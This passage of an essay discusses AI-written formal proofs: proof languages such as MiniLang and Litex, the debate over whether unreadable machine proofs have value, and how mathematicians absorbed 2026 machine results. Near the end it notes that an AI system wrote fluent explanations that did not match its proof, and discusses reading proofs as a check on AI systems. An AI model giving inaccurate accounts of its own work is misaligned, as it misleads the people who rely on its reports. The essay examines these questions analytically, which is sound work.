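One of the few direct tests used Isabelle, whose proof language, Isar, imitates mathematical prose. Isar includes connecting words such as "also" and "moreover" that look interchangeable but have different effects. In *IsaMini*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed MiniLang, a smaller language for Isabelle that leaves out such features. They trained models on Isabelle proofs in each language, then tested them on 2,962 theorems from real projects.

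MiniLang also came with a stronger version of Sledgehammer, Isabelle's tool for handing goals to automatic provers. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested each language with and without it. One model had these success rates on the first attempt:

| Language | With stronger automation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLang | 69.1% | 35.5% |
| Isar | 63.9% | 40.2% |

MiniLang scored about five percentage points higher than Isar with the automation and about five points lower without it. The automation added at least 23 points in either language. Without the automation, MiniLang requires the model to apply a tactic to each goal separately, so the model must get the number of remaining goals exactly right. In Isar, one powerful tactic can often finish them all.

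The way a model works with a proof assistant can matter as much as the language. An AI prover usually edits a text file and receives error messages with line numbers, which shift after every edit. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for MiniLang that edits a tree instead. Each node is a step of the proof and shows the goals the step leaves, so the model doesn't have to search for them. The model writes the steps in JSON.

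On a set of difficult program-verification problems, an agent that edited MiniLang as text used 3.9 times as many tokens as the tree agent. On easier problems, the tree agent spent far fewer tokens on reading but wrote more, because JSON is wordier than a proof script, so the saving did not come from shorter proofs. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) found a similar effect in Lean. With the same model and the same 60 competition problems, one set of tools gave the best accuracy and another the lowest cost.

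A new language has few existing proofs for models to learn from, but this may be only a small obstacle. The tree agent solved 72 of 73 competition problems in MiniLang using Claude Opus 4.5, which was released before the large public collection of MiniLang proofs. But MiniLang is close to ordinary mathematical reasoning, so the result may not hold for a language that is further from it.

Litex, by Jiachen Shen and colleagues, tries to look even more like ordinary mathematics. The author states facts, and the checker searches for a reason why each one holds. Shen, in *Litex*, gives this example, which means that if a real number x equals 2, then x + 1 = 3 and x² = 4:

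```
forall x R:
    x = 2
    =>:
        x + 1 = 3
        x^2 = 4
```

The Lean version beside it takes eight lines, although an experienced user could finish the proof with one command, `norm_num [h]`. In an earlier release, Litex's developers claimed it was 2–10 times as fast as Lean. They have since dropped that claim and describe the software as experimental.

Litex keeps its proofs short by building routine mathematics into the checker. For each fact, the checker reports which rule or earlier fact it used, which helps an AI agent. But a receiver has to trust all those built-in rules, whereas Lean's tactics can do similar work outside the kernel, so the receiver doesn't have to trust them.

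*Visored* (2026) describes a prover for mathematics in controlled natural language, which is ordinary language restricted by fixed rules. A proof in such a language may read like prose, but it is still formal if a program can check every step.

### Which parts of an exchange have to be formal

Suppose one AI system sends another a new theorem about prime numbers. To cite it, the receiver needs the formal statement, the definitions and a proof that its own checker accepts. A mistake in any of these could affect every result that depends on the theorem.

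The sender can also include a plan for proving a stronger version. The plan can be in prose, because a wrong plan only wastes some of the receiver's computing time. Formalizing the whole plan in advance would require much of the work it was supposed to guide.

Records of failed attempts can be useful too. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes lemma plans in prose and then tries to prove the lemmas in Lean. It uses its failures to judge whether to try again or start over with a new plan, which cut costs by 28.2% on average without reducing performance. The agent learned from its own failures, so the saving may be smaller when the record comes from a different system.

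A report that an attempt to prove a lemma failed is different from a claim that the lemma is false. Before abandoning the lemma for good, the receiving system should ask for a formal counterexample, because a mistaken claim could make it give up an approach that works.

Explanations can stay informal. A few sentences about why the argument works may help the receiver adapt it, though two copies of the same model might transfer that information faster by sharing a cache. A kernel could check any theorem mentioned in the explanation, but not whether the explanation is helpful.

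## What is lost when no person reads the proof

Many mathematicians who object to machine-written proofs accept that the theorems are true. They object because they think a proof's main value is in helping people understand the mathematics, which people do by reading the proof and reworking it in their own terms. Nobody can read a proof written for machines, so in their view it has little value beyond certifying its theorem.

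### Where the objection comes from

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the plan to prove programs correct by formal methods. Their article, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use it elsewhere. It argued that formal proofs about programs were too long and tedious for anyone to do this with them, so they could not earn the same trust. The article also repeated an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year and ignored most of them, which would mean that most human proofs don't go through this process either.

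In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether a proof is still a proof if nobody can survey it, meaning look it over and check all of it. Mathematicians could not survey the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, because a computer had worked through the cases. Tymoczko imagined a community with a mathematical genius called Simon. At first the others check Simon's proofs. Later Simon announces results whose proofs are too long to write down, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was a similar appeal to authority, though a better-founded one, and that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing the concept of proof.

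Formal proofs partly answer this worry because, unlike Simon's unwritten proofs, they can be checked. Anyone whose computer has enough memory can run their own checker on the Riemann hypothesis export, but people who don't are still taking somebody's word. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, says he believes theorems checked in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority.

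Mathematicians relied on authority long before Lean. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, gives the classification of finite simple groups as an example. Mathematicians announced that it was complete in 1983, but one case stayed open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in more than 1,200 pages. The original proof is spread over hundreds of articles, and no referee read all of it.

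William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* is the best-known account of understanding as the product of mathematics. Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a dense style that few people could absorb, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field, although many good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to explain how he thought, and that field grew. All these proofs were correct and written by humans, so the difference came from how much other people understood.

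### What it is worth to know that a theorem is true

Thomas Hales instead values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. His experience with the Kepler conjecture shows why. He announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. According to Fukui, the journal's referees worked on it for years, reported that they were 99% certain, and said they could not check all the computations. Expert readers had tried to do what the social process requires, and they could not settle whether the proof was correct. Hales started a formal proof in 2003 and finished it with collaborators in 2014.

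Knowing that a theorem is true can also be useful to people who never see its proof. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was guaranteed to always give the right answer only if the Riemann hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's proof covers those functions, so the test is now guaranteed to work. Someone who runs it on a thousand-digit number gains nothing extra by understanding the proof.

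The mathematician Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that using mathematics cannot be neatly separated from understanding it, mainly because people who lack the relevant understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Suppose an engineer asks whether the swaying of a bridge eventually dies down, and an AI system proves that it does. The bridge may still sway far enough to break before then. A mathematician who understood the problem would have told the engineer to ask how far the bridge could sway.

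This is a good reason to want people who understand the subject, but it doesn't show that they must understand every proof. The engineer needed to know the difference between the long-term behaviour and the peak, which any course on vibrations covers. The blog post *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) lists both benefits of a proof: it establishes that a statement is true, and it gives an understanding of why. A machine-written proof can establish the truth of a theorem without giving anyone that understanding, and how much this matters depends on what people want to do with the theorem.

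### Specification, regress and utility

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three critics from 1979, return to the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They respond to OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts and describe it as pollution of the mathematical literature. They go further than most critics in arguing that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof at all and carries a single bit of information, verified or not verified. They make three charges, which they call specification, regress and utility.

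Specification concerns definitions. In 1750 Leonhard Euler stated that a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it. Mathematicians needed about a hundred years of counterexamples and argument to find a definition of "solid" that fits the theorem. DeMillo and Lipton fear that AI systems will skip this work and prove correct theorems about the wrong objects.

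Unfaithful statements are a real danger, but writing a formal proof can also expose a hidden assumption. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a 60-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The argument relied on certain polynomials not being squares, but it needed the stronger claim that their values are never squares. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Lean did not point to this mistake, but to finish the formal proof Fukui had to state the missing claim as a separate assumption, and then saw that the paper contained no proof of it.

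DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, because the definitions will never be entirely right. This prediction was already wrong for Fermat's Last Theorem, and it is wrong for the Riemann hypothesis, which their article still treats as a conjecture.

The regress problem is the question of who checks the checker. DeMillo and Lipton recall Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compiler can hide a flaw in the programs it produces that reading their source code won't reveal. Proof-checking kernels do have bugs, and a false theorem in a shared library could invalidate everything that depends on it. But their article overstates how much a reader has to trust. It includes the language model's reasoning and its translation into Lean among the things to trust, though neither can make the kernel accept an invalid proof unless the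 kernel has a bug.

The most serious objection to unreadable proofs concerns their usefulness, because it would apply even if the definitions and the checker were perfect. On this view, a proof is useful because other people can apply its techniques to new problems. DeMillo and Lipton compare an unreadable proof to a computation of the trillionth digit of π. They also say, correctly, that theorems of the form "if the conjecture is true, then …" are valid whether or not anyone proves the conjecture, but this doesn't help someone who needs the conclusion, as users of Miller's primality test did.

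The single-bit description is nearly right for a succinct proof or a large SAT certificate, but much less accurate for the original Riemann hypothesis release, because another prover can cite any of its lemmas. DeMillo and Lipton do not count this kind of reuse because they consider only what people can take from a proof.

They sensibly propose that an AI company pick one theorem and send someone to explain it and answer questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks. This would test whether anybody understands the proof, which Lean cannot do, but not whether the theorem is true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably have failed this test on the day of its release, because Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

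### What mathematicians reward

Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, blames the trouble partly on the profession, which gives jobs and prizes for proving hard theorems even though much of the difficult work lies in finding the right definitions. His example is one of his own preprints. Its Theorem 0.5 was easy to state and prove once he had the right concepts, and the hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding a language for it. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but he then used one of its definitions to solve a well-known conjecture, and that theorem made his reputation.

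The arrangement worked while a solution to a famous problem was good evidence that the author had found a new idea. AI systems weaken this evidence because they can sometimes solve a problem by combining known methods at great length. Tao (2026) similarly argues in *Math 2.0* that problem-solving is only a proxy for the long-term goals of mathematics. The proxy was fairly accurate while proofs were scarce, but Tao considers it actively harmful to keep optimising for it now that they are abundant.

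One harm is that mathematicians work less on a problem once it is solved. Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. A company that releases hundreds of solutions could have the same effect across whole fields, since explaining a machine's proof usually earns less credit than being the first to prove the theorem.

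But the profession sometimes rewards later work on a theorem that has already been proved. DeMillo and Lipton mention Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg's elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which mathematicians celebrated although the theorem had first been proved half a century earlier. Universities and prize committees can change what counts as an achievement, since it is a convention. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

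### How quickly people have digested machine results

Digesting a proof means reworking it until people can follow it and connect it with what they already know. In 2026, mathematicians did this quickly for several results that AI systems had found.

In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the day of the announcement five mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, posted a short version of the proof that they had checked themselves. According to Kallel and El Louadi, they traced the main ideas to earlier work in number theory and algebra, and one of the five, Will Sawin, later added an explicit constant. The timing suggests the group had seen the proof before the announcement.

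The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July. The conjecture concerns maps that take n complex numbers to n others by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed near every point, and the conjecture said that polynomials could then reverse the whole map. Alpöge announced the counterexample, a three-dimensional map, on 20 July after working with Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in Isabelle the same day.

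Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) a day later. He noted that people can verify the map very quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. This leaves open where the map came from. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that some simple properties explain which monomials (products of powers, such as x²y) appear in the formulas, but they could not explain the monomials' coefficients.

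In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number n of variables. 3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three literals in each clause. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly, at roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. The result came with a formal proof in Lean, but people did not have to rely on it for long. Lance Fortnow reported that month, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

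Other results have been much harder to absorb, such as OpenAI's disputed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. Within four weeks, at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples were circulating. Kallel and El Louadi say the unit distance result was easier to absorb because it had five expert readers, which the Connes result lacked. The subject probably mattered too, since Connes's conjecture concerns von Neumann algebras, and far fewer people can judge an argument about them.

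The Riemann hypothesis is an intermediate case. Rubinstein had a 164-page first version of the guide ready the day after the release, but even the later version leaves the hardest part to Lean. Fukui reports that three days after the Lean community certified the proof, three mathematicians proposed an open collaboration to write a version that people can read. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist quoted by Torres, expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

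Proofs written by people can also fail to win acceptance. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about sums of whole numbers. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair. The journal of Mochizuki's institute published the work in 2021, but most mathematicians still do not accept it, even though Mochizuki wrote it in prose and defended it.

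People can read and rework at least some machine-written proofs, so the claim that nobody can is too strong. But the successes are mostly famous results that attracted the best experts. If each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release had needed five experts, as the unit distance result did, the release would have required 1,860 expert assignments. DeMillo and Lipton are right that producing proofs has become easy much faster than human attention has grown. Most of those proofs may go unread even if people could read them.

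### What comprehension involves

People can understand a theorem without reading its first proof. Hardly anyone learns calculus from Isaac Newton's own writings, and students probably understand it better from later, reworked versions. An AI system could in principle do some of this reworking, if someone can say what makes a version easier to understand.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, offers a partial answer from a 1980s doctoral project on understanding computer programs. The project included a study of programmers who thought aloud as they worked, and a program that searched other programs for known patterns, or motifs, and replaced each one with its name. Similarly, a programmer who sees code that adds up a list in a loop and then divides by its length thinks "average" and stops following the individual steps.

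For mathematics, this suggests that a proof is easier to understand if it is short when written using a library the reader already knows. When a proof mentions groups, the reader can use everything they have learned about groups. Letovsky accepts that there may be other criteria but thinks size is hard to dismiss.

A proof's size is probably not enough to measure how easy it is to understand, since the edition of the Riemann hypothesis proof made for human readers is much longer than the compact one. The measure also depends on the reader, because an AI system that knows all of Mathlib recognises many more motifs than a graduate student.

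Reworking a proof may also train a person in a way that reading a good explanation does not. Friedman borrows an example from Bessis. To see why a straight line meets a circle in at most two points, a person can try to picture one that meets it in three, and failing to do so is convincing. Mathematicians build their intuition through thousands of such attempts, and reading a certificate or summary cannot replace them. This supports asking students to keep proving things themselves even if machines could do it for them, but it is a weaker reason for people to rework every new proof.

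### What a formal proof keeps and what it discards

An explanation written after the formal proof has to start from what that proof contains. A proof term preserves every inference, the statement of every lemma it cites, and a complete record of which results depend on which. A program can use this record to find the lemmas that other results depend on most, or the assumptions that the argument never uses. The second version of Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results that the Lean development uses, which shows readers what mathematics the proof relies on.

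The released code does not include the motivation for the proof. Alpöge set out to adapt a method that Sergei Stepanov invented for function fields, where a version of the Riemann hypothesis was already a theorem. Stepanov counted the points on a curve by constructing a function that vanishes to high order at each of them. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing to high order, so the new proof imitates it with long chains of a construction called a theta lift. Fukui notes how struck Alpöge was by the length of the chains, about √X. A number theorist who knows this background can see what the chains are for, but the code establishes the facts about them without recording that they replace high-order vanishing.

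A finished proof also leaves out failed attempts, although a reader who wants to extend it would like to know which obvious shortcuts fail. An AI system's logs may still hold this information, so its developers could publish a summary with the proof. Worked examples are easier to add afterwards. A general proof doesn't need them, but Rubinstein's guide works out the simplest case in full, for a figure-eight curve called the lemniscate.

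Someone can partly recover the reason for a definition by changing it and seeing which theorems fail. Lean's definition of a prime number excludes 1, and the definition alone does not show why. If 1 counted as prime, 6 could be written as 2 × 3 or as 1 × 2 × 3, so the theorem that every number has only one prime factorisation would fail. An AI system can test any definition this way and report the failures. They provide a good reason for the definition, though it may not be the author's reason.

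### Testing an explanation against the proof

An AI system can easily write a fluent explanation that doesn't describe how the proof works, as happened in parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. People therefore need ways to test whether an explanation matches the proof.

A paper can link each step of its prose to the formal result that establishes it. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), which AI agents largely wrote, does this. A file that accompanies the Lean code lists the declarations for every numbered statement and proof step. It also records differences in form, for example where the bound in the prose is "at most a constant times n" and the Lean code gives the constant. The human author read the whole main text, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

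A stricter test is to turn the outline into a theorem. Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, does this for the two stages that follow the hard estimate about primes. A separate Lean theorem explicitly assumes that estimate and concludes the Riemann hypothesis. Two kernels accepted the theorem, which shows that the outline is logically sound at those stages. Links to 107 declarations in the source code help readers confirm that the original argument takes the same route.

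An explanation can describe every step of a proof accurately and still mislead readers about which steps matter. If it calls a lemma the key idea, one could test that claim by hiding the lemma from an AI prover and asking it to complete the proof from the other results. If the prover quickly succeeds, the lemma was convenient but not essential.

One could also give the explanation to a weaker prover that has not seen the formal proof, and measure how often it can rebuild the argument. As a control, the prover should also attempt the proof with an explanation of a different theorem, to check that the content of the explanation makes the difference. One could similarly test human readers by asking them to prove a variation, such as the same result under a weaker assumption. Someone who has only memorised the explanation will probably fail, while someone who has understood it has a fair chance.

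### Reading as a check on AI systems

When nobody reads a proof, people also lose a chance to check the AI system that wrote it. The critics of machine-written mathematics say little about this loss, though DeMillo and Lipton briefly mention that relying on verifiers to police machine-generated proofs assumes that the machines are benevolent.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, sees formal methods as a way to oversee AI systems whose arguments are too complex for people to follow. A person checks the question and leaves the answer to a verifier. This works well for theorems, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its author meant to deceive. The person still has to decide what to ask, and Miranda thinks people may be unable to delegate that decision. The method also covers only what someone can state formally. A kernel can confirm that a program meets its specification,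 but it cannot check an AI system's advice about whether to build the program.
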